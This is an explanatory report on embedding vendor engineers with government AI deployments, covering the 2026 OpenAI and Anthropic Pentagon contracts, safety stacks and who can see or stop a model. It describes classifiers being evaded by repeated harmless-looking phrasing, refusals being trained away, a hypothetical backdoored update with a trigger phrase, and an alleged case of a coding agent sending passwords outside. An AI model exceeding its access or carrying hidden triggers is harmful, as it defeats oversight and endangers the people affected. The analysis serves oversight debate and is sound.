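# Forward-deployed engineers as a safety mechanism for AI in government and enterprise use

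## What forward-deployed engineers do, and how an AI model reaches a sensitive network

A forward-deployed engineer (FDE) is a software engineer employed by a technology vendor who works inside a customer's organisation, fitting the vendor's product to the customer's tasks and keeping it running. Palantir, an American company that builds data-analysis software for governments and businesses, coined the title about twenty years ago. Other firms have since copied it, and Fortune (2026) listed Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among those now hiring for the role.

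Palantir created the job of forward-deployed engineer because its software was of little use to customers without someone on site to make it work. The job acquired a second purpose in February 2026, when OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, presented these engineers as one of the safeguards against misuse of its models. OpenAI had agreed to supply the models for classified work at the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025. The engineers would hold security clearances, the models would run only in data centres, and OpenAI would operate its own filters around the models.

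### Origins at Palantir

According to Gold House's *Shyam Sankar*, a short biography of Palantir's chief technology officer, Sankar joined in 2006 as the thirteenth employee and pioneered the role. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar* he recalled that the company designed its first product for customers who had already brought their data together in one place. Customers claimed that they had. Their data turned out to be "a complete mess", and joining it up became a larger business than the analysis that Palantir had set out to sell. Nobody could do that work from California. Fourth Age's *What is a Forward Deployed Engineer, Anyway?* traces the military flavour of the title to early employees who worked from forward operating bases and ships. (Fourth Age is a consultancy that partners with Palantir, so it has an interest in the role's reputation.)

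An episode from Afghanistan shows what a vendor's employee could do in such a place. In November 2011, roadside bombs killed four soldiers of one US Army brigade within five days. The brigade's intelligence analysts had spent a day and a half trying to make a map with the Army's own data system. One of them wrote to software companies for help, and Palantir sent a field representative who was already in the country to Kandahar. The analyst told The New Republic that in three hours the representative produced ten times more information, including four earlier failed attacks with the same type of device, which the team had missed. The command asked to buy the software for $2.5 million. Army headquarters refused, and the unit got it only after a congressman appealed to the Army's chief of staff.

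The representative in Kandahar handled live intelligence about a war. He was there because the analysts wanted him, and his job was to make the product useful to them. The Army was responsible for making sure the unit used it properly.

Artificial intelligence made this kind of help more necessary. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone footage. In a talk reported by Pirate Wires, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the software could detect cars and people well enough. It failed in use, he said, because the surrounding work ran on whiteboards, slides, paper and chat messages, with no place for the software's output to go. He concluded that "the real issue is workflow", which is what an FDE builds.

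### The work, and who pays for it

Palantir's projects often start from an open question, such as "Why are we delaying so many flights?", an example from its job advertisement *Forward Deployed Software Engineer*. Suppose a military supply command wants a language model to read maintenance reports and warn of parts that will run short. The FDE first finds the reports, which are usually in several databases in different formats, and connects them. The FDE then works out which reports the model receives, what instructions it gets, who sees its answer, and whether a warning only appears on a screen or places an order. Next, the FDE writes tests, for example a few hundred old reports with known answers, and runs them again after every change. Once the system is live, the FDE spends much of the week dealing with failures. A data feed stops, a new version of the model formats its answers differently,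 or the model declines a request that the staff think is legitimate. To the customer, a refusal looks like any other fault, and the FDE is the person on hand to fix it.

Ted Mabrey, Palantir's head of commercial business, told Stratechery that the median trial became an application in daily use within six to eight weeks. The engineer has to build the application and make it run, whereas a management consultant may leave after recommending it.

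The vendor employs the FDE, sets the FDE's goals and decides on promotion. Palantir also absorbs much of the cost of installation because, according to Sankar, bearing that cost gives a company a strong incentive to improve the product until installation gets cheaper. Mabrey described the engineers as a way of holding Palantir to account for whether "the software [is] doing what the customer actually needs". To guard against misuse, they would have to hold the customer accountable to the vendor instead.

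Here the job differs from that of an inspector or auditor. An auditor may also be paid by the organisation under audit, but works to a published standard and signs an opinion that outsiders rely on. An inspector usually has a legal right to enter and demand records, and reports to an authority that the inspected party does not control. An FDE has the access that the customer grants for the task. FDEs, whom Fourth Age calls the "eyes and ears of the product team", do report back, but on where the product falls short.

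The FDE has one real advantage over an inspector, which is that the engineer connected the databases and built the workflow, and so understands what the system is for. An inspector would need weeks to gain the same understanding. If the supply command's tool began to draw on citizens' phone records, the engineer who had to connect that source would be among the first to know. The engineer would learn much less about a new use that needed no new connection, such as a different question typed into the same box.

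### From the vendor's computers to a classified network

A language model is physically a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Most customers never have the weights and instead use the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text over a network to the machines that run the model and receive text back.

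The vendor adds a set of safeguards to the model, which the industry calls a safety stack. Safety training changes the model's weights so that it tends to decline certain requests. Classifiers are smaller models that read prompts or outputs and flag or block those that match a forbidden category. Logs record who sent what and when, and human reviewers can read them afterwards. Safety training remains in the weights wherever the model is installed, but classifiers, logging and review work only if somebody runs them there.

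That place can be the cloud, meaning data centres whose computing power customers rent and reach over a network. It can also be the edge, meaning a device in the field that carries its own copy of the model and can work without a connection. Palantir has FDEs for edge work too. A listing on Clera, a jobs site, describes a "tactical edge" post that involves fitting the company's software onto hardware as small as a single server blade.

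An air-gapped network has no connection to the public internet or to the vendor's own systems. A model can be both in the cloud and behind an air gap, because cloud companies run separate data centres for government secrets, cut off from the internet. So although a "cloud-only" deployment rules out a copy on a drone, staff at the vendor's headquarters may or may not be able to see what the model is doing.

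The Pentagon grades cloud services by impact level (IL), according to the sensitivity of the information that they may hold.

| Level | Information | Usual network |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public or low-sensitivity | Public internet |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified: no secrets, but restricted handling | NIPRNet |
| IL5 | More sensitive unclassified, including some national security systems | NIPRNet |
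| IL6 | Classified, up to Secret | SIPRNet |
| Outside the scale | Top Secret | JWICS |

NIPRNet connects to the internet, but SIPRNet and JWICS are air-gapped (IBTimes UK, *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*). To put a commercial model on SIPRNet, the vendor or its cloud partner installs a copy of the weights in a data centre inside that network, and the department authorises the service at IL6. Users then call the model through an API that exists only on that network. Later updates can enter, and logs can leave, only through transfers that the government controls.

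People also need authorization to see classified information. A security clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with information up to a given level. To see particular information at that level, the holder must also have a need to know, meaning that their duties require it. The officials in charge of the information decide whether they do. An FDE with a Top Secret clearance who works for the supply command may therefore have no access to an intelligence unit's work with the same model, even if that unit is down the hall. The engineer also cannot describe classified work to colleagues at the vendor who lack the clearance or the need to know, which can include the vendor's chief executive.

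Models can also reach a sensitive network without a vendor arranging it. According to IBTimes UK's summary of a *WIRED* investigation, an employee of the contractor Accenture allegedly linked a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to a Pentagon system on NIPRNet. The tool reportedly ran there for about two months with administrative access and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit. If the allegations are true, an FDE assigned to an official deployment would have had no particular reason to notice the tool.

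### The contract dispute of 2026

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to develop prototypes (CDAO, 2025). Anthropic, the maker of Claude, later refused a follow-up deal for classified networks unless it prohibited domestic spying and autonomous weapons, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. OpenAI's contract amendment is dated 27 February 2026, and the company publicly defended it the next day. On 3 March Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, barring its products from the department's contracts. A district court in California found one designation unlawful in August, but the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September, according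 to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

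### Helping, observing and stopping

Saying that a vendor's engineers are "in the loop" can mean that they help the customer use the model, observe what the customer does with it, or have the authority to stop a use. One person may do all three, but each requires different powers, and having one of those powers doesn't entitle an engineer to the others.

To help users, an engineer needs a desk, a clearance and the customer's goodwill. Helping is the function with the longest record, and the one that the published part of OpenAI's contract describes. The Intercept found a clause under which company engineers will assist government employees in using the system, including at combatant commands. This help can make a system safer in an ordinary sense, since an engineer who knows the model's weaknesses can steer a unit away from tasks the model does badly, but it can also make a harmful use work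 better.

Observing how a model is used requires logs, or at least regular contact with the people who type the prompts. The observer also needs a standard to compare that use with and someone with the right clearance to report to. An engineer who builds a workflow in March and moves to another unit in April has helped, but sees almost nothing of what the workflow does in May. Even engineers who stay cannot watch thousands of accounts just by working on site if there are only a handful of them. A reviewer who reads logs, however, can observe a great deal without meeting a user.

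Stopping a particular use of the model requires a technical means, such as control over the classifiers or the power to suspend an account, a contractual right to use that means, and a vendor willing to accept the consequences of using it against a large customer. An FDE may have none of these. An FDE who objects to a task can decline to work on it and call a manager, but the model will keep answering requests in the meantime.

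A vendor that asks for a real power to stop a model has to negotiate knowing that the department may treat a supplier's ability to limit the model's use as grounds for excluding the supplier. In the Anthropic appeal, the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court still found a risk, because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Steptoe notes that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's objection that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. One of the three judges dissented and would have required malicious intent. If the full court takes the dissenter's view, the department may no longer be able to exclude a supplier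 on this ground.

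## What the contracts and company statements promise

OpenAI gave its fullest public account of the classified agreement in a post of 28 February 2026, *Our agreement with the Department of War*. The company set three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scoring of citizens. It also claimed that the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. Outsiders had only OpenAI's excerpts until September, when The Intercept published parts of the paperwork, which it had obtained through a lawsuit. The government had blacked out much of it.

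### The four layers

OpenAI described four layers of protection. The first is the place where the model runs: the deployment is cloud-only, which the company argued rules out fully autonomous weapons. The second is the safety stack, which OpenAI runs itself and over which it claims "full discretion". It wrote that it would not supply models with "guardrails off" or without safety training, and that running and updating its own classifiers would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". The third layer is the wording of the contract. The fourth is staff, namely cleared FDEs "helping the government", with "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". (Alignment researchers study how to make models behave as their developers intend.)

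In OpenAI's account, the classifiers do the verifying. The engineers' only stated task is to help, and the researchers will "help improve systems over time". When OpenAI explained why its models could not end up powering autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, it relied on the safety stack, the contract and existing law, and presented having its personnel in the loop as a supplement, "for additional assurance".

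The contract permits the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. It then sets limits, which OpenAI quoted.

| Red line in the post | Clause in the contract, as first published |
|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities", meaning the Fourth Amendment (the constitutional limit on searches), two surveillance statutes, an executive order and department directives |
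| No directing of autonomous weapons | The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | The system will not take over "high-stakes decisions that require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same rules |

Each clause is narrower than the corresponding red line. If department policy allowed a weapon to choose its targets without a person's approval, the red line would still forbid using OpenAI's model in that weapon, but the clause would not. The clauses OpenAI quoted also cover only what the department may do, not OpenAI's rights to run classifiers, read logs or keep staff on site, which the other layers depend on.

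After widespread criticism of the surveillance clause, OpenAI announced additional wording on 2 March. It bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The department understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data it buys from commercial sellers. According to OpenAI, the department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement.

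Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the two sides had agreed on the new surveillance wording but not formally signed it. The amendment The Intercept obtained dates from 27 February, so it cannot show whether they signed later. Nate Evans, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told The Intercept in September that the signed agreement reflects all three red lines.

OpenAI wrote that if the government breaks the contract, "we could terminate it", though it did not expect a violation. Termination would take the model away from every unit that uses it, including those that had nothing to do with the breach. OpenAI would also first have to learn of the breach and be sure enough of its reading of the contract to act. A classifier in the safety stack can instead block one kind of request and let the rest through. But without the clause that governs the safety stack, an outsider cannot tell whether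 the department would have to accept a block on a request it considers lawful or would have grounds to call OpenAI in breach.

### What the lawsuit brought out

The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages on the department's deals with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic.

HigherGov, a database of government awards, lists OpenAI's underlying deal as an "other transaction agreement". Most of the standard federal purchasing rules don't apply to these agreements, so the parties negotiate most of the terms themselves, and the undisclosed text matters more than it would in an ordinary purchase. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that a vendor's power to restrict how the government uses its product depends on the purchasing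 route, the type of contract and the terms the vendor negotiated.

The 27 February amendment, as quoted by The Intercept, lets OpenAI send its engineers to "warfighting support settings including, but not limited to, combatant commands". A combatant command is a headquarters that directs operations in one region, such as the Middle East, or for one function, such as transport. In its post, OpenAI had mentioned engineers "helping the government" but not warfighting.

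This could both help and hinder oversight. An engineer at a combatant command is much closer to the uses that matter than one in Washington, and would have a better chance of noticing if a tool for summarising reports had become a tool for choosing targets. But the same engineer would also be helping a headquarters at war, among colleagues who urgently need the system to work. Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge who studies AI in war, saw no safeguard in these terms. She told The Intercept that they show engineers "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing.

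The amendment also contains a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The heading could refer to OpenAI's oversight of how the department uses the model, the department's oversight of how well the model performs, or both. The section may contain answers to most of the open questions about the embedded staff, but while it stays secret, only people who have read it can take any assurance from it.

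The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received on Google and xAI. OpenAI may therefore have obtained something its competitors did not. The comparison is weak, though, because the government had not yet handed over the equivalent documents on those companies' classified deployments.

The original agreements of July 2025 give all four companies another way to learn about military use. The companies may receive "appropriate briefings on DoD operational missions and threats", and they hold tabletop exercises (discussion-based simulations of real situations) with the department and forecast risks from their own future models. A vendor could learn a good deal from briefings about what the department intends, but the department decides what goes into them, and a briefing on plans doesn't show what users typed, as a log would. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute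 and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected to the forecasts, arguing that companies should not judge the risks of their own products.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

One released version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, would change the engineers' job considerably if it were in force. It lists the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables, and defines these as models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports what each side said about this version.

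OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the phrase. According to Evans, the document was an early draft by the department, which removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. Jacob Bliss, a department spokesperson, said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with the company.

The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A separate paper that both parties signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003. The Justice Department lawyer who represents the Pentagon in the lawsuit first confirmed that the document with the phrase was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. Days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

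Both denials are specific, and OpenAI's explanation is the most likely one. The signature of 6 February is harder to explain, but it doesn't prove which text of P00003 the parties had in front of them. The amendment of 27 February has the same heading about mission models, and the government redacted everything beneath it. Under either account, the department asked for a model that rarely refuses.

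Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards on the model". It could also mean something milder. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes, and a military planner would run into such refusals constantly. A vendor could train most of them away and still run a separate classifier that looks for domestic surveillance. A low refusal rate on its own therefore doesn't show that the red lines have been dropped. It does show that the customer will push for fewer refusals from the engineers on site, who get the complaint each time the model declines. If OpenAI had to deliver low refusal rates, removing refusals would be part of an FDE's contractual work.

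### Whether the wording adds anything to the law

The main legal objection to the agreement is that "all lawful purposes" permits whatever the law permits, and that the limits which follow mostly repeat the law. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, an essay, points out that only a few statutes restrict which weapons the US military may use. They cover chemical and biological weapons and, at times, mines, among others, and none is relevant to AI. That leaves the department's own policy, and *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, adds that the department can change many of its rules whenever it likes.

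OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so a later change would not loosen the limits. Its head of national security said that the company intended "lawful" to mean lawful at the time of signing. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) compares OpenAI's claim with the published language, 150 years of Supreme Court decisions and the standard treatise on American contract law, and concludes that the claim appears to be wrong.

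The published text gives OpenAI some support. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, which suggests a fixed version, but it does so in a sentence about testing such systems before use. The sentence that requires human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" and gives no date. If the department later rewrote its policy to require human control in fewer cases, the natural reading is that the contract would follow the new policy. OpenAI's intention would count for more if the department had publicly said that it shared that intention.

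The objection about surveillance was strong at first and is weaker now. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Fortune that the government may lawfully buy large amounts of personal data from brokers, and that using AI to analyse it may in effect be mass surveillance that no law forbids. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, had told a questioner on X that the Pentagon "has no legal authority" to do this. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) disputes this, citing a declassified government report from 2022 that describes such purchases, including by the Department of Defense.

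The 2 March wording closed much of that gap. It covers data that the department buys, so if the parties signed it, it forbids something that current law allows. TechRadar reported that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, conceded to critics that the original language had "left legitimate questions unanswered". He also said that the world should not have to rely on trust in AI companies or intelligence agencies.

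Critics then turned to the words "intentionally" and "deliberately". An anonymous former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that the word "intentional" is a "get out of jail free card". When American agencies intercept foreigners' communications in bulk, they also collect messages to and from Americans. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out that the government calls this incidental collection and has long maintained that it isn't intentional surveillance of Americans. If an analyst gives the model a bulk file of intercepted foreign messages and asks for a summary of everyone in it, the summary will describe Americans, but on the government's usual reading nobody has broken the clause.

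Brad Carson, who was general counsel and then under secretary of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count it as "surveillance" if a model compiled files on private citizens from federal and commercial databases. He also did not believe that the contract excludes the NSA. Carson is not neutral, since he co-founded a political fund that campaigns for AI regulation and gets some of its money from Anthropic. His doubt about the NSA is still reasonable, because OpenAI said the department had "affirmed" that exclusion but quoted no clause. In the same article, Alan Rozenshtein, a former lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division, said that OpenAI could settle such questions only by releasing the contract. He worried that the company and the department might understand the same words differently. Mulligan had already written that she did not agree that she was "obligated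 to share contract language".

An embedded engineer would face all these ambiguities. Tech Policy Press asked OpenAI to define "mass domestic surveillance" and to say which forms of it, if any, the law now permits. Without that definition, an engineer who came across the analyst's summary could report that something looked wrong but could not say that the department had broken a contract term.

### Safeguards or "safety theater"

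OpenAI's argument that the contract's wording was never the main protection is stronger than its reading of that wording. Boaz Barak, a researcher at the company, made this argument in a personal post, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026). "The true test of this deal is not the contract language," he wrote, but the safeguards that OpenAI builds and its ability to monitor use. He argued that a safety stack need not be perfect to prevent mass surveillance, because such surveillance is "mass".

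If a classifier recognises only one surveillance request in a hundred, the chance that it misses all of a thousand such requests is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004 percent. That argument assumes that the classifier has an independent chance of catching each request. If a program sends a thousand requests in the same harmless-looking form, a classifier that misses the first will probably miss them all. The argument also depends on somebody receiving the flag and acting on it, which the published terms do not cover. Barak himself thought it was too soon to know whether the conditions in the deal would be sufficient.

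Jessica Tillipman, a government contracts specialist at George Washington University's law school, offers some independent support for this argument. Tillipman (2026) argues that OpenAI's control of the cloud deployment and the safety stack may constrain the department more in practice than the express prohibitions Anthropic wanted. But she thinks the debate has overlooked a larger failure, which is that the government cannot secure adequate transparency and audit rights when it buys AI. Vendor control doesn't provide either to anyone outside the two organisations.

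The extent of OpenAI's control is also unclear. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in early March that Hegseth would have the final say on the Pentagon's use of the contract, according to a CNBC report cited by The Intercept. This is consistent with "full discretion" over the safety stack if OpenAI decides what the model will answer and the department decides what to do with the answers. Under that arrangement, an engineer who learned that a unit was misusing an answer the model had properly given would have no say in how the unit used it.

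In a leaked memo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's contract "80% safety theater", according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. OpenAI made the opposite case in its February post. It wrote that other laboratories had reduced or removed their guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies, while its own red lines were "more enforceable" because of the cloud-only deployment, the safety stack and the cleared staff.

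Anthropic may have had most of the same safeguards. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the version of Claude on classified networks came with trained refusals, classifiers that could block a request or flag it for later review, and FDEs who could monitor queries. He relies partly on private sources, and he does not know whether the contract guaranteed the monitoring or the department merely allowed it. If he is right, OpenAI's contrast with earlier agreements was unfair to Anthropic. His account also counts somewhat against Amodei's phrase, since Anthropic had used similar safeguards itself. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also had written prohibitions. It chose to lose the follow-up deal rather than accept a new contract without prohibitions, so its leaders evidently did not think engineers and classifiers were enough.

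### Google and the agreements of May 2026

OpenAI had asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company. Known details of the later deals suggest that the companies received different terms.

Google reached an agreement for classified work in April. According to press reports, Google has no veto over how the government uses its model and agreed to help adjust the filters around it. OpenAI, by contrast, claims full discretion over its own filters. If the reports are accurate, a Google engineer inside the department could have the same clearance and daily work as an OpenAI engineer but be the person the customer calls to loosen a filter. Hundreds of Google employees had urged their chief executive that week to refuse classified work. They warned that harmful uses could happen without their knowledge because the work is secret, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia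 and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026).

On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight companies: Google, OpenAI, SpaceX (which had merged with xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Nvidia and the startup Reflection. Some early reports left out Oracle. The companies would supply AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". A Pentagon official told the Los Angeles Times that some companies had active contracts and that formal contracts with others were still to come. OpenAI said its agreement was the one it already had.

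The few public details suggest that the companies' terms differ, although The Decoder presumed that the other seven had accepted the same usage terms as OpenAI. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) quotes an unnamed person familiar with one company's agreement, who said it calls for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. A source told the Los Angeles Times that Nvidia's deal requires use consistent with civil liberties, constitutional rights and applicable law. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that guardrails are "negotiable" and that the companies "have different views on that".

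Nvidia and Reflection also make open models, whose key components others can download and build on. A department that holds such a model can run it without the developer's classifiers or staff, so a safeguard that depends on the vendor's presence may not apply to those suppliers.

Termination, OpenAI's stated remedy, is also a much weaker threat when OpenAI is one of eight suppliers than it would be if OpenAI were the only one. Michael told CNBC that depending on one company would have been irresponsible, and that the department made sure it had several after its dispute with Anthropic. Toh and Mullins (2026) write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the deals after the dispute appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Tillipman calls the whole approach "regulation by contract" and considers it profoundly inadequate.

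### What nobody has published

Neither OpenAI nor the department has made public the facts that would show what the embedded staff can do:

- How many engineers and researchers there are, and at how many sites. By The Intercept's count the department has over two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees.
- What the staff may see. A clearance does not settle the need to know, and no published clause entitles them to prompts, outputs or logs.
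- Whom they report to, and how much they may tell managers at OpenAI who lack the clearance.
- What "in the loop" means. A researcher in the loop might approve sensitive requests before the model answers, read a sample of them a month later, or only advise on the next version of the model.
- Whether any of them can halt a use, and whether a commander or the secretary can overrule them.
- Whether anyone outside the two organisations, such as a congressional committee or an independent auditor, receives their findings.

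The number of staff at a particular command might be a legitimate secret, but it is harder to see why a reporting line or the existence of a power to halt would be. Barak similarly wrote in defense of the deal that not everything about classified work can be public, but "we can and should at least be public about the process".

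## How the place where a model runs changes the vendor's control

Some of the answers missing from the public record depend on engineering as much as on contract terms. A vendor that runs a model on its own machines can read the logs and close an account without sending anyone to the customer. When another party runs the machines, the vendor needs that party's cooperation to do either, even if the contract entitles it to both. The table compares four common arrangements, though the parties can agree on exceptions, such as giving the vendor's staff accounts on another company's servers.

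| | Vendor's own cloud | Classified cloud run by another company | Air-gapped installation run by the customer | Edge device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | Vendor | Cloud operator, inside the government's network | Customer | Whoever has the device |
| Who can read logs | Vendor | Operator and customer; vendor only through cleared staff with access | Customer | Customer, if the device keeps logs and reconnects or returns |
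| Who can update the classifiers or the model | Vendor, at any time | Operator, after the government accepts the vendor's new version | Customer, if it wants the new version | Customer, device by device |
| Who can suspend service | Vendor, within minutes | Operator or customer; vendor only with an account on the servers | Customer | Whoever controls the device; nobody at a distance if the link is down |
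| What an FDE on site adds | Knowledge of what the logged requests are for | Possibly the vendor's only view of the logs | A view of whatever the customer shows | Help with installation, and no view of use in the field |

### Four places to run a model

When a model runs in the vendor's own cloud, the whole safety stack and its logs stay on the vendor's computers. If reviewers find a new form of misuse, engineers can adjust the classifier the same day, or end the customer's access by revoking the key that identifies its software. An FDE can add context that the logs lack. For example, a log may show that a user asked for a summary of 4,000 names, and the FDE may know whether those people applied for a job or attended a protest.

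When a model runs in a classified cloud operated by another company, the government must approve any new classifier that goes in and any record of a suspicious prompt that comes out. An embedded engineer may therefore matter more there than in the vendor's own cloud, because a cleared employee with an account on the classified servers could be the only person at the vendor who ever sees that a prompt was flagged.

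When the customer runs an air-gapped installation itself, its administrators decide whether to leave the classifiers on and how long to keep the logs. The contract can forbid them to remove the filters, but the vendor would have no way of knowing if they did. Even safety training offers limited protection, since people with the weights and enough expertise can train the refusals away.

An edge device such as a drone has a small computer, so it usually runs a smaller model and may have no room for separate classifiers. An FDE can help install and test the model but won't be present when the drone flies. A vendor could build in an expiry date, after which the model stops unless someone renews it, but a military customer is unlikely to accept equipment that might stop working during a long loss of contact.

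### What Anthropic could see and change

The fullest evidence about a classified deployment comes from Anthropic's lawsuit in California. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) takes many of its undisputed facts from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. The department had used Claude Gov, a version of the model for national security users, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) traces that route to a late-2024 partnership with Palantir, which brought Claude to defence and intelligence agencies on Amazon's cloud.

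Anthropic supplied the model to the department or to a main contractor and had no further role in the deployment. It could not view the department's prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" the model. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a monitor that recorded risk scores for prompts and could not block anything. Anthropic could not read the scores, so they were useful only if somebody on the government's side did. Anthropic also had no technical way to enforce the two prohibitions in its usage policy, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

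The department had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, but the clearance did not let the company see what users typed.

Anthropic also could not quietly adjust the model later. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and the company cannot patch it like ordinary software. It has to train a new model to replace the old one. Before each replacement, the cloud companies and the department tested the new model themselves. They gave it prompts that imitated real work and compared its answers with baseline results and human responses. Anthropic answered questions and requests but did not supervise the testing.

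Anthropic had a strong interest in giving this account, because its case depended on showing that it could not sabotage a deployed model. AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes Ramasamy as saying that the company has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". In April Anthropic told the appeals court in Washington much the same, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The department controls the systems in question and had every reason to produce contrary evidence, but it produced none. Its lawyers eventually told the California court that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

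The sworn account also conflicts with Zvi Mowshowitz's report that classifiers could block requests and FDEs could monitor queries. Engineers may have seen some queries while sitting with users, even if the company had no direct view of its own. But a monitor that cannot intervene cannot block requests, so the accounts still conflict on that point. The undisputed court record deserves more weight than his sources, some of which are private.

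### What "cloud-only" can mean on a classified network

OpenAI claims far more control over its safety stack than Anthropic had. But in its February post it did not name the company that operates the data centres, the network they belong to or their classification level. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle all run clouds and joined the May 2026 agreements, but that does not establish which of them, if any, hosts OpenAI's classified service.

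Who the operator is matters because the meaning of "a safety stack that we run" is less certain when the model isn't on OpenAI's own servers. If the servers are air-gapped, no one at OpenAI's headquarters can run anything on them. OpenAI's software could still filter every request, but someone on site would have to start it, maintain it and read what it flags.

OpenAI's claim could be true under those conditions if three requirements were met. Its cleared employees would need accounts on the servers so that they didn't depend on the operator's staff to tell them what the classifiers had found. They would also have to have a recognised need to know for the flagged material. Otherwise an engineer might learn that the classifier had flagged forty prompts but not be allowed to read any of them. Finally, the servers would have to receive new versions of the classifiers quickly, because users learn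 which phrasings get past an old one.

The best technical case for embedded staff is that an air gap removes the connection through which a vendor normally supervises its model, and cleared employees can replace part of that supervision. Whether OpenAI's employees do so depends on their accounts and permissions. These are worth asking about because Anthropic had a cleared company, a monitor and written red lines, and still received no information from the deployed system about how it was used.

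### The same power as a wartime risk

The department can see a vendor's control over a deployed model as a weakness in its own equipment. Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the department, wrote the risk assessment behind the company's exclusion. In that memo, dated 2 March, he warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". On 17 March he told the California court that the company's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off the model before or during an operation.

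A week later he filed another declaration, which dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. A developer could in principle train a model to behave normally unless a rare phrase appears, and testers who don't know the phrase might miss the problem. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no basis for thinking that Anthropic would do this, and noted that many suppliers of defence software could slip something into an update.

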